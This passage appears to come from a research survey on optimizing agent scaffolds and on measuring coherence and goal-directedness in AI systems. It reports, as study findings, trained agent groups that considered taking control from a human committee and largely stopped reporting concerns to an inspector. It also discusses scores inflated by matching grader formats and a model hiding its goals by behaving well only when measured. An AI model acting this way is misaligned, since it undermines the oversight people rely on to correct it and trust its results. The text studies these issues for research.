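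The method improved all five systems that Wu and colleagues tested and used the equivalent of about 700 full runs per system. Accuracy on medical questions rose from 57.5% to 69.1%, and the score on HotpotQA rose from 33.8 to 50.5. The gain on a coding benchmark was smaller, from 36.7% to 38.9%.

The more closely the local rewards track the overall score, the more the parts share an objective. Given two outputs of a component, the local rewards scored the one with the better expected result higher 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% on the medical system to 91% on the coding one. GPT-4o, prompted with 20 examples to make the same judgement, was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The local rewards also reflect quirks of the overall score. HotpotQA's score penalizes extra words, so the local reward for the answer module was higher for short answers, and the optimized prompt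 set a limit on length.

Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Optimas converges to a point where no change to a single component helps. Two modules could still get stuck using prose notes when they would do better by both switching to tables.

### Rewards for single steps

Process rewards score each step of a run. Zhang counts them as a form of credit assignment. They work well in mathematics, where a grader can often check one line at a time, but an agent's actions are harder to judge because the value of a web search, for example, depends on what it returns. Some methods therefore train a critic that can see the correct answer, which is hidden from the agent. Others have a model estimate how the run would have gone without a given step. Zhang warns that such an estimate reflects the model's beliefs about the step, and becomes evidence of the step's real effect only if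 someone restores the earlier state and reruns the agent from there.

The way a method combines step scores also affects which run it ranks higher. Suppose one run has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has three that score 0.6 each. The first run has the higher total, 1.9 against 1.8, even though one of its steps is probably a fatal mistake. A method called PURE uses the lowest score instead of the sum, so it ranks the second run higher, 0.6 against 0.1. According to Zhang, its designers wanted to stop models from padding a solution with safe-looking steps.

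Another option is to reward progress. One method in the survey credits turn t with

c_t = log P(success | history up to t) − log P(success | history up to t − 1),

and a related one uses the change in a learned progress score. Take the coding agent that cycles from a fast version of a function to a short one, then to a guarded one and back to the fast one. Give the three versions progress scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. One lap earns

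−0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.

An agent that repeatedly cycles through the same versions gains no total reward, provided that the estimator gives the same version the same score each time. If each module were instead rewarded separately for its own kind of change, the agent would gain reward on every cycle.

GRPO and mmGRPO give all the parts the same objective. Optimas and progress rewards also aim at a single objective, but each part receives an estimate of it that can be wrong. Separate grades for a clear plan and fast code are different objectives, and training on them doesn't reconcile them unless the grades happen to agree. Some methods combine shared and separate objectives. SHARP, which Zhang describes, adds a score for tool use and an estimate of each agent's contribution to the team's reward.

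### One model in every role, or several

A developer also has to decide whether the modules share weights. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) describes separate models for each role as a more recent interest and one shared model as the most common approach. CURE, for instance, trains a single model to write both code and the tests for it.

When the planner and coder share weights, a training update based on the planner's output also changes the coder. This tends to spread habits across roles, which could make the system more consistent but can also prevent useful specialization. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, found this loss of specialization in cooperative video games. They gave each agent its own small set of added weights on top of a frozen model and trained every set on the team's score. In a game about cleaning a river and eating apples, some agents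 became cleaners and others eaters, though nobody had assigned those roles. When the agents instead shared one set, they drifted toward identical behaviour.

The team's score was a poor guide to whether the agents cooperated. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, a pair scored well because one agent did all the work while the other stood idle. In another kitchen, where the layout requires hand-offs, the agents learned to pass things to each other. In a harvesting game, agents learned to keep more of the apple patches alive, but their reward barely changed.

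A coding agent could resolve a conflict between its modules in the same one-sided way. If the coder learns to ignore the planner, the agent stops circling and its score rises. The planner keeps its old priorities, but they no longer affect the result.

### An organization trained on one reward

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger group on a common reward. One copy of a 120-billion-parameter model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, which are copies with the same weights but their own role descriptions and histories. All the copies share files and a message board. Everything any of them writes gets the same advantage, calculated from the group's total reward. Kimi K2.5's developers had trained only the agent in charge and frozen the rest, partly because they couldn't tell which agent deserved the credit.

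A time limit gives the agents a reason to work in parallel. A message that helps a teammate gets the same reinforcement as the work it made possible, so the agents can learn both to communicate and to do the task.

The groups reorganized themselves over 200 training steps. On tasks to build software from scratch, the share of plans that divided the code among several agents fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which one agent writes the code and others test and review it rose from 22% to 49%. On software tasks more generally, leads rose from about 1% to 11% of hires, and the chief executive inspected a lead's work 25 times as often as that of other specialists. The share of groups with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67%. Groups also moved toward a single owner of the code on benchmarks outside the training set.

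This looks like a case where optimizing the whole run made a system more unified, since a program with one author has fewer conflicts to settle. But part of the organization came from the researchers, who supplied the chief executive and the message board and penalized groups that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed.

Working with eight specialists improved the trained model's results modestly. It scored higher than it did alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average across all 16 rose by 3.6 points. A single agent that could write as much text as the whole group achieved about four fifths of the overall gain, but took about three times as long. The group did worse than the single agent on two of the three software benchmarks.

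Zarov and colleagues also tested the agents in situations they had not trained on. In a stag hunt, each of eight agents chooses between a safe small reward and a larger one that it gets only if at least six agents choose it. The share choosing the larger reward fell from 98% to 56% during training. In a game about contributing to a common fund, contributions peaked at 81% of what the agents had, fell to 31%, and ended at about half. When the agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%.

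In the stag hunt, the agents more often mentioned that the small reward was guaranteed and that the others might not cooperate, but their reasoning did not become more selfish. Yet the others were copies with the same weights, trained for 200 steps to earn rewards together. If that training had produced a general aim of doing well as a group, the stag hunt should have been easy. The agents seem instead to have learned how to cooperate on particular kinds of work.

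Behaviour that the reward didn't cover also changed. In one scenario, the agents could take control from a human committee. None of 2,400 agents did, although at least 88% considered it at every stage of training. Early in training, every group reported at least one concern to an independent inspector. From step 100 on, at most 7% of groups reported to the inspector or petitioned the committee. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they didn't test this.

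### Moving a scaffold into the weights

Developers can also train a model to do what a scaffold does, then remove the scaffold. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to imitate examples, so it is never directly rewarded for the score of a run.

The method starts with an automated search for a good scaffold in each of three domains: spreadsheets, everyday apps (AppWorld) and chemistry. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, then attempts training tasks in a minimal scaffold with one command-line tool. Before each of its responses takes effect, a stronger model compares it with guidance drawn from the scaffold found by the search and makes the smallest correction needed to follow that guidance. The small model then trains on the corrected runs and is tested in the minimal scaffold without the stronger model. The table gives the percentage of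 test tasks it solved or, for AppWorld, the percentage of groups of three related tasks.

| Domain | Before training | Before training, better scaffold | Trained on one domain | Trained on all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spreadsheets | 31.0 | 39.0 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| AppWorld | 26.8 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 39.3 |
| Chemistry | 12.0 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 21.0 |
| Average | 23.3 | 41.7 | 44.3 | 35.8 |

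The three specialized models did slightly better on average than the original model with the better scaffolds. Imitating the stronger model's own solutions to the chemistry tasks didn't help, so the model seems to have benefited from corrections to its own attempts. Ye and colleagues identified 28 habits that the original model showed only with the better scaffolds. The trained models showed these habits without those scaffolds in 82.3% of the relevant cases on average. For example, they always inspected a spreadsheet before editing it, but read back their changes in AppWorld only half the time.

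The model trained on all three domains is the most interesting one for coherence. Three separate scaffolds can have conflicting rules that the developer never has to reconcile, but one set of weights has to accommodate them all. A rule that occurs in more than one domain, such as checking the result before finishing, could become a general habit. The model could equally learn a separate set of habits for each domain and use whichever fits the task.

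The results are compatible with both. Training on all three domains helped with spreadsheets, but the resulting model scored almost 20 points lower on AppWorld than the specialized model. Ye and colleagues expect more data and a better mixture to narrow that gap. They tested only the domains used in training, and a general habit would also have to appear in a domain outside it.

### A different scaffold for each task

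*Turbo Harness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and fits the scaffold to each task. It starts with the best scaffold from a Meta-Harness search and a playbook summarizing which edits worked or failed in that search. A small model, the editor, reads the task, the scaffold's code and the playbook, and writes a patch. The main model then does the task in the patched scaffold.

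The main model stays frozen, and GRPO trains only the editor. For each training task, the editor proposes several patches, the main model runs with each one, and the formula from the start of this section turns the results into advantages. The score covers the whole run, but GRPO uses it to train only on the editor's call, which comes before the run begins.

On a set of bugs from 25 code repositories, the agent with Claude Haiku 4.5 as its main model fixed 64.0% in the patched scaffolds, compared with 50.7% in the unpatched one. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the fix rate rose from 70.7% to 88.0%, and the average number of steps fell from 23.1 to 8.7. The gain on long command-line tasks was smaller, from 50.5% to 55.5%. The editor needed both the training and the playbook. With Haiku, an untrained editor with the playbook reached 50.0%, and an editor trained without it reached 49.3%.

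This kind of optimization can make a system behave differently from task to task. One patch may add a strict checking step and the next may remove it to save time. Each can be right for its own task, and the editor may choose between them by a consistent standard. But GRPO only compares patches for the same task, so it never directly tests whether choices on different tasks are consistent. Any consistency has to come from the editor's weights, the playbook and the scaffold that every patch starts from. Patching the scaffold for each task also makes the system harder to inspect in advance, because the scaffold that will handle a task doesn't exist until the task arrives.

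## Controlled comparisons: what an optimized scaffold does better

When an optimizer raises a system's score, the system may be solving the same tasks more often, or it may be solving tasks it could never solve before. An average score can't distinguish these cases. Suppose scaffold A always solves one task and never solves another, while scaffold B solves each of them 30% of the time. A succeeds in 50% of its runs and B in 30%. With ten attempts per task, though, A still solves one of the two, while B has a 97% chance of solving each at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

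Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. If the system makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n all failed. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate and measures reliability. Pass@k for a large k measures reach.

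### More reliable, with little more reach

Kim, Seo and colleagues (*Elicitation or Expansion?*, 2026) used Meta-Harness, the code search that keeps full run records, to optimize scaffolds around frozen models. They then ran each system 64 or 128 times per task. They compared the optimized system with the initial scaffold around either the same model or a stronger one. The table gives pass rates in percent on three text classification datasets for two open OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

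| Dataset | Attempts | 20B, initial | 20B, optimized | 120B, initial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symptom2Disease (diagnoses) | 1 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| | 64 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| LawBench (criminal charges) | 1 | 18.9 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| | 64 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| USPTO (chemical reactions) | 1 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| | 64 | 28.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |

On LawBench, the small model with the optimized scaffold beats the larger model by 16.05 points at one attempt per case. The larger model takes the lead at eleven attempts and is 4 points ahead at 64. With the initial scaffold, the small model solved 53 of the 100 test cases at least once. With the optimized scaffold, it solved 49 of those and 7 others. The 49 shared cases account for 21.02 of the 25.14 points that the small model gained at one attempt, so the optimization mostly helped it solve more reliably the cases it could already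 sometimes solve.

Scaffolds can help more when the system gathers its own information, because they affect which evidence the model finds. One HotpotQA question depends on an article about George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*. In the initial scaffold, the second search only restated the question, and none of 128 runs found the article. The optimized scaffold searched for a name that turned up in the first round. With the same model weights, it found the article in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122. The two searches also fit together better, since the second built on the results of the first, but a single rule about how to write the second query is enough to explain this without a lasting aim.

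Gains like this were less common on hard tasks. On HotpotQA overall, both optimized scaffolds with Qwen3-8B beat the larger Qwen3-32B at one attempt, and one still did at 128. On the hard questions, neither beat it at any number of attempts. After 128 attempts, the small model had solved 70.7% of the hard questions in the initial scaffold and 70.7% to 73.2% in the optimized ones, compared with 78.0% for the larger model. These percentages fit a set of 41 questions, so the larger model's lead is only two or three questions. But all 40 scaffolds from one search fell short of the larger model. A new search that concentrated on hard questions raised pass@1 from 56.9% to 59.3% without solving any more of them.

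Optimization raised the share of hard AppWorld tasks that GPT-OSS-120B solved within 128 attempts from 82.5% in the initial scaffold to between 88.9% and 92.1% in the optimized ones. The best optimized result only matched what the same model achieved in the initial scaffold with a higher reasoning effort setting.

The text classification scaffold transferred poorly. Kim and colleagues gave it labelled examples from three new datasets, and its pass@64 was 6 to 11 points below that of the initial scaffold. They traced some of the failures to a rule that picks a prompt by the number and length of the labels. One prompt allows several labels per answer, which suits LawBench, where a case can involve several charges. The rule also picks this prompt for a dataset of bank customers' questions, where each question has exactly one label, so an answer with the correct label counts as wrong if the model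 adds another.

### What a higher pass rate leaves open

Suppose an optimizer raises the small coding agent's pass rate from 50% to 70%. The planner and the checker may have stopped undoing each other's work, or the coder may now save the function under the file name that the tests expect. Either change would make success more reliable and could raise pass@k, but only the first would make the system more coherent.

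Kim and colleagues removed some of this ambiguity by relaxing their graders. The strict HotpotQA grader accepted "Marcy Playground" but rejected "Marcy Playground was formed first." It scored Qwen3-32B below Qwen3-8B when each had one attempt. A grader that accepted correct answers inside longer sentences reversed the order.

Formatting and similar details can account for nearly all of a gain. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) examined each instruction in optimized prompts and other artifacts, then added only the rule that looked most important to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with reported gains above 3 points, adding this one sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The rule often matched an answer format that the grader required. When they repaired the graders and rescored the same artifacts, the median gain fell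 from 17.6 points to 0.8.

A gain that remains under a relaxed grader could come from steadier pursuit of a goal, but it could also come from a better search query or a useful fact in memory. Telling these apart requires measuring goal-directedness directly.

### Better scaffolds or just more attempts

An optimizer runs the agent many times before it returns a scaffold, but a developer could use those runs to attempt the tasks directly. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89 command-line tasks that Lee and colleagues used. Each method got five rounds or attempts per task. The scores are percentages, averaged over three models and two repetitions.

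| Method | No access to the tests | With the tests, solved within five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 (one attempt) |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| One solution, revised repeatedly | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One scaffold, evolved across all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A scaffold revised for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without the tests, the model had to choose among its five separate attempts itself, and this still worked better than evolving a scaffold. With the tests, the evolved scaffold solved 69.7% of tasks in one attempt, 2.1 points more than the initial scaffold. Wang and colleagues compare this with 82.0% for separate attempts, but the comparison is lopsided because the 82.0% counts the best of five attempts, selected using the tests. When both get five attempts, the evolved scaffold is only 3 points behind.

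They also evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, chose among them on 10 more and tested the winners on the other 34. Scores rose 1.2 points with one model, did not change with another and fell 1.4 points with the third, so the average gain was about zero. These results give no sign of a general improvement, though a test of 34 tasks could easily miss a gain of a few points.

Results were different on long games. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, the agent has to discover the rules and goals. Its score depends on how efficiently it acts compared with people. Wang and colleagues let the agent revise its own memory, tools and instructions while it played. With a budget of 2,000 actions, this raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 43.3 to 77.5 and that of GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2. When the agents could revise only their memory, the scores were 59.3 and 25.9. The tools they wrote included ones for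 comparing frames and marking routes. On five other long games, scores rose less, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

Coherence arguments also imply that optimization should help more on long tasks, where actions have more time to undo each other. But these games were long, gave detailed feedback and left more room for improvement, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of these three factors. Each scaffold was fitted to a single game, so the optimization didn't select for priorities that hold across games.

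Even within a search, learning from earlier designs can matter less than making many of them. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) reran Hu and colleagues' Meta Agent Search in three versions, varying which designs they showed the model that proposes new ones. Each search ran for 30 rounds, mostly with 128 training examples. Averaged over three searches and four datasets, the best hand-designed starting agent scored 49.0 on held-out questions. The winning agent scored 52.2 when they showed the model every earlier design, 55.9 when they showed it only the starting agents, and 55.2 when they showed it the seven best designs so far.

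Showing the proposer only the best designs gave better results than showing it all of them on two of the four datasets, and slightly worse results on the other two. It also made the agents more similar in which questions they got right. The agents used GPT-3.5 and the proposer was GPT-4o. Both models are old, and a current proposer may learn more from an archive. When El and colleagues included the cost of the search, a designed agent became cheaper per correct answer than the starting agents after about 15,000 questions on two datasets, but never did on the other two.

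### Writing good changes and following them

Optimization can produce large gains on unseen tasks if the starting scaffold is weak enough. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, gave five leading models a deliberately simple scaffold for each of four kinds of task. Each model edited the code, tested its versions on a limited number of tasks and submitted one of them for a hidden test. The budget allowed four full passes over each of two practice sets. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the submission achieved,

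g = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

In 111 scored runs, Claude Opus 5 had the best average score on questions about a document collection, at 0.63. A score is the gain over the starting scaffold as a share of the tasks that scaffold failed, so 0.63 means an increase from 34.1% solved to about 75.6%. On command-line tasks, the best average was 0.29, an increase from 24.1% to about 46%, and the weakest optimizer's gains were too small to distinguish from noise. The best practice score was usually higher than the score on the hidden test, so an optimizer that trusted it would overestimate its progress.

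Models that tried changing more parts of the scaffold tended to gain more. Models that spent more of their actions reading evaluation output tended to gain less, even though full run records had helped in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Both patterns are only correlations, and the short summaries of each task may have been enough here. One optimizer made seven edits and then submitted the original scaffold.

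Lin, Wu and colleagues found much smaller differences between optimizers in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026). They let seven models write updates to an agent's prompts, memories and skills (saved instructions for a kind of task). On each of three benchmarks, the average gain from the best model's updates was at most 3.1 points higher than the average gain from the worst model's. Ursekar and colleagues allowed edits to all the code, which may be why the choice of optimizer mattered more in their experiment.

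The model using the updates made a bigger difference. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained the most, rising 19.3 points from 20.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6 points from 74.2%, and the weak Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 points from 3.6%. Opus had less room to improve, but that doesn't explain Qwen3-32B's small gain. On another benchmark, Qwen3-32B opened a saved skill in only 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus. When it did open one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus.

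Agents also followed instructions less closely as a run went on. A language model scored how closely each agent followed a skill, from 0 to 1. Opus's score fell from 0.89 just after opening the skill to 0.80 at the end of the run, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 0.52 to 0.13. If an optimizer reconciles two modules by writing a shared priority into their prompts, a weak model may therefore drop that priority partway through the run, leaving the system's behavior incoherent even though the scaffold's text is coherent.

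Some optimized instructions do carry over. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, applied one optimization method to coding agents in eight programming languages with three models. The resulting scaffolds shared a set of abstract working habits, which the researchers could combine into one scaffold for all the languages. The agents had to learn each language's tools and commands separately.

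### A ceiling for a frozen model

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask how far a system can improve if its weights never change. Let V be the quality of its work, which starts at V₀ and can't exceed a ceiling B, and let η₁, η₂, η₃ and so on be the gains from successive rounds of revision. The gains can't add up to more than the room available:

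η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀.

If V₀ is 0.6 and B is 0.9, at most 30 rounds can each add 0.01 or more. So gains must eventually shrink toward zero unless the ceiling, B, rises.

Applying this to a frozen model with a changing scaffold involves two assumptions. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can extend what the system can do while the weights stay fixed. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it to check patches it couldn't check before. The second is that the weights set a ceiling that no scaffold the model can build will raise. If both hold, improvement must eventually stop, but it need not be slow or steady before then. Safety checks that only look for retraining would miss a jump caused by a new scaffold.

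The George Litto case supports the assumption that a scaffold can expand what a model can do. The limit of what a model can do with any scaffold is harder to test, because a search that fails to beat a stronger model may have missed a better scaffold. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-20B with an optimized scaffold outscored GPT-OSS-120B on HotpotQA, 89.0% to 85.3%, even at 128 attempts. So a small model's limit can be higher than a larger model's results in a plain scaffold would suggest.

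Even a system at its ceiling can have conflicts between its parts, as long as they don't lower its score.

A system that just picks the best of its agents' answers can do no better on a task than its best agent did on that task. A majority vote can do better than any single agent, but only if most agents are right on each task. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested this with 30 agents (five runs of each of six set-ups, using two Claude models). Most of the agents failed on 23 of 55 software tasks (42%), and there was at least one task that none of them solved. All 30 used one company's models, so a more varied group might do better. A checker that uses the same model as the coder may similarly overlook the mistakes that the coder tends to make.

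The same experiment measured the gains from repeated revision. The workers had four rounds per task, and each attempt was scored by the share of tests it passed. Between successive rounds, the best score so far rose by an average of 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029 for the stronger model, Claude Sonnet, and 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The gains shrank as predicted, but they could have done so even without a ceiling, because the loop stopped working on a task once it passed. Solved tasks then counted as zero improvement in the average, and the remaining tasks were harder.

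Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also looked at 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the changes got smaller as the session went on. They found the same pattern in 9,395 human programming sessions from before AI tools. People generally make big changes first and polish later, which is enough to explain this pattern.

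They describe an experiment that would test their argument, but they didn't run it. It would keep one model fixed and compare four scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one in which the agent writes new tools and keeps them for later rounds. Every round would run, even after a success. The experimenters would record the gain per round and use pass@k to estimate reach. Kim and colleagues covered part of this by comparing reach across scaffolds with the model fixed, but their scaffolds don't form such a progression and they didn't measure the gain per round.

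### How small a gain an optimizer can detect

An optimizer can only select for improvements that it can tell apart from luck. Suppose that two versions of a scaffold each solve about half of their tasks. A single attempt then has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If each version attempts n separate tasks, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of

√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n).

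For a gain of one point (0.01) to equal two standard errors, the standard error has to be 0.005, which gives

n = 0.5 / 0.005² = 20,000 tasks per version.

Even with that many, an optimizer that accepted only gains of at least two standard errors would miss a true one-point gain about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 39,000.

Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed considerably, because only tasks on which they disagree contribute to the difference. If the versions disagree on 10% of tasks, the calculation becomes 0.1 / 0.005² = 4,000 tasks. A version that is one percentage point better would then win about 220 of the 400 disagreements and lose 180. The reduction is smaller if runs are erratic, since even two identical versions will then often disagree.

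Repeated runs on a fixed set of tasks also help detect small gains. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) analyzes 60,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Over ten runs of the same agent, the best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation was often around 1.5 points. With that much variation, reliably detecting a one-point gain takes about 36 full runs, or 18,000 attempts, per agent.

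Repeating a task reduces the effect of luck on its result but doesn't add a new task. In a 2026 worked example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, two agents each attempt five tasks three times. Each agent's fifteen attempts count as only five observations, so the apparent difference between the agents is not statistically significant.

Actual searches use far fewer tasks. GEPA, for example, first tries a new prompt on only three. Zeng and colleagues measured the consequences using 100 candidate skills for command-line tasks, estimating each skill's true quality from many runs. Some skills were better than others, but selection rules based on one or two runs per task picked the better of two skills only 49% to 50% of the time, and language models acting as judges did no better.

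The version that wins a small trial also tends to look better than it is. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), three modified coding agents led their initial trials. On new tasks, two of them scored 0.35 and 0.39 points lower than the original. The third scored 4.10 points higher, but that difference was not clear enough to count as an improvement.

An optimizer can also miss small gains from coherence. The planner and checker lost 3 points because they divided their budget badly. If an optimizer tests the corrected version and the original on 100 separate tasks each and keeps the one with the higher score, it chooses correctly about 66% of the time. For a conflict that lowers the score by one point, this falls to 56%.

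A slight advantage can still add up over many decisions. Suppose that half of all proposed changes add a point and the other half subtract one, and that the optimizer runs a fresh trial for each. It gains about 0.06 points per proposal on average, compared with 0.5 if it always chose correctly. Over 60 proposals, about as many as in a typical Meta-Harness search, it gains roughly 3 points instead of 30. An agent that repeats the same steps until its time runs out might lose 20 points, and a trial of 100 tasks will nearly always detect a loss that large. Selection this strong should remove conflicts that make whole runs fail but leave many of the smaller ones in the scaffold.

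## Behavioural measurements of coherence and goal-directedness

A higher success rate doesn't show that a system pursues its goal more steadily, so several research groups have tried to measure coherence and goal-directedness separately from success. They mostly tested models with no scaffold beyond the few lines of code that deliver each prompt and carry out each action.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

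Fears about misaligned AI usually assume that a very intelligent system would consistently pursue one wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned this because people are highly intelligent but still inconsistent and self-undermining, which he called being "a hot mess". He ran a survey in which one group ranked various animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group judged something to be, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it.

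Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with a measurement. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all questions:

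error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error.

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

For coding tasks, the answer is a list of which tests the program passed. If an agent passes a test with probability p, that test adds (1 − p)² to the squared bias and p(1 − p) to the variance, for a total error of 1 − p. Suppose one agent always passes the first of two tests and always fails the second, while another passes each test half the time. Both have a total error of 1. The first agent has an error-incoherence of 0 because its variance is 0, while the second has an error-incoherence of 0.5 because its variance is 0.25 on each test, which adds up to half its total error.

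Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models (o3-mini and o4-mini) and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, questions about AI risk (such as how the model would respond to being disconnected), and SWE-bench. The question-answering results concern bare models, while the SWE-bench results concern composite systems because the agents used tools. Nobody optimized the agents' scaffolds as part of the study.

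The most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the rise. To hold difficulty fixed, Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each question at the median reasoning length. The longer samples had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Longer runs on SWE-bench showed the same pattern.

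Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall, but their error-incoherence fell with size only on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest ones, it stayed flat or rose slightly. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer stepping toward the minimum of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks ended up closer to the minimum, but their bias shrank much faster with size than their variance did. This suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move toward it reliably.

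Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. For example, if the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.075 and error-incoherence to 43%.

An optimizer could add this averaging to a scaffold with a few lines of code, and the system would look more coherent even though no module's priorities had changed. But averaging works for answers to questions and not for most actions, because an agent usually can't retry a step differently once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

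### Does variance measure incoherent goals?

The best-known criticism is RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026). One of its objections is that a ratio doesn't measure how much error there is. By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly incoherent even though it hardly ever fails, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent.

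The ratio can make an agent look less coherent when it has become more reliable, which is a problem for comparing scaffolds. If an agent passes every test with the same probability p, its error-incoherence is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which equals p. An optimizer that raises this agent's pass rate from 50% to 90% therefore also raises its error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.9.

The measure can also miss the kind of incoherence that coherence theorems are about. The coding agent that cycles among a fast, a short and a guarded version of a function has circular preferences. If it cycles until its time runs out on every run, it fails every test every time, so all of its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. Conversely, varied behaviour can serve a single goal. One commenter on RobertM's essay points out that the best strategy in many games is to randomize.

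One of the researchers behind the study replied that "coherence" had been a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", which a later version changes to "error-incoherence".

Sohl-Dickstein defended the substance, arguing that the measure is meant to predict what a model's failures will look like, not how often they will happen. If the failures are mostly variance, a model that pursues an unintended goal is less likely to pursue the same one in every copy and at every moment. He also argued that a model that deceptively hides its real goal would show up as bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted. That seems right if the model acts on its goal during the test. But RobertM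 is worried about a model that behaves well whenever it is being measured, and dividing its observed errors into bias and variance would not reveal that.

Other critics accept the measurements but doubt the explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments on reasoning length don't establish the paper's conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the total hides failures with different causes and remedies. For a coding agent, the link between length and variance could go in either direction, because small errors have more time to accumulate in a long run, and an agent that has already gone wrong takes more steps.

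### Do a model's preferences fit one ranking?

A more direct test of coherence is to ask a model for its preferences and look for contradictions. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then assigned each outcome a utility, using the set of utilities that best predicted the choices. Larger models' choices fit a single ranking better and contained fewer cycles. Larger models also tended to value a lottery at close to the average value of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

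These results concern bare models answering questions about hypothetical outcomes. Critics object that the preferences models express change with the question format, as Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). A forced choice also can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, so it is a poor test of whether a model's preferences are complete.

Sensitivity to wording matters more in a composite system than in a bare model because each module has its own prompt. The same model could rank short code first when prompted as a planner and guarded code first when prompted as a checker.

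### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Goal-directedness needs a different kind of test, because a system can be consistent without pursuing a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Given a hypothesised goal, written as a utility function, MEG measures how much better that goal predicts the system's decisions than chance does.

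Even a goal-directed system may not be very good at reaching its goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the system could have. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, so that it assumes nothing except the goal and the level of skill. MEG uses whichever of these policies π′ predicts the real decisions best:

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log π′(D) − log(1/n) ) ].

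The sum runs over all decisions D, n is the number of options at each one, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and walks toward it 80% of the time. The best predictor also gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

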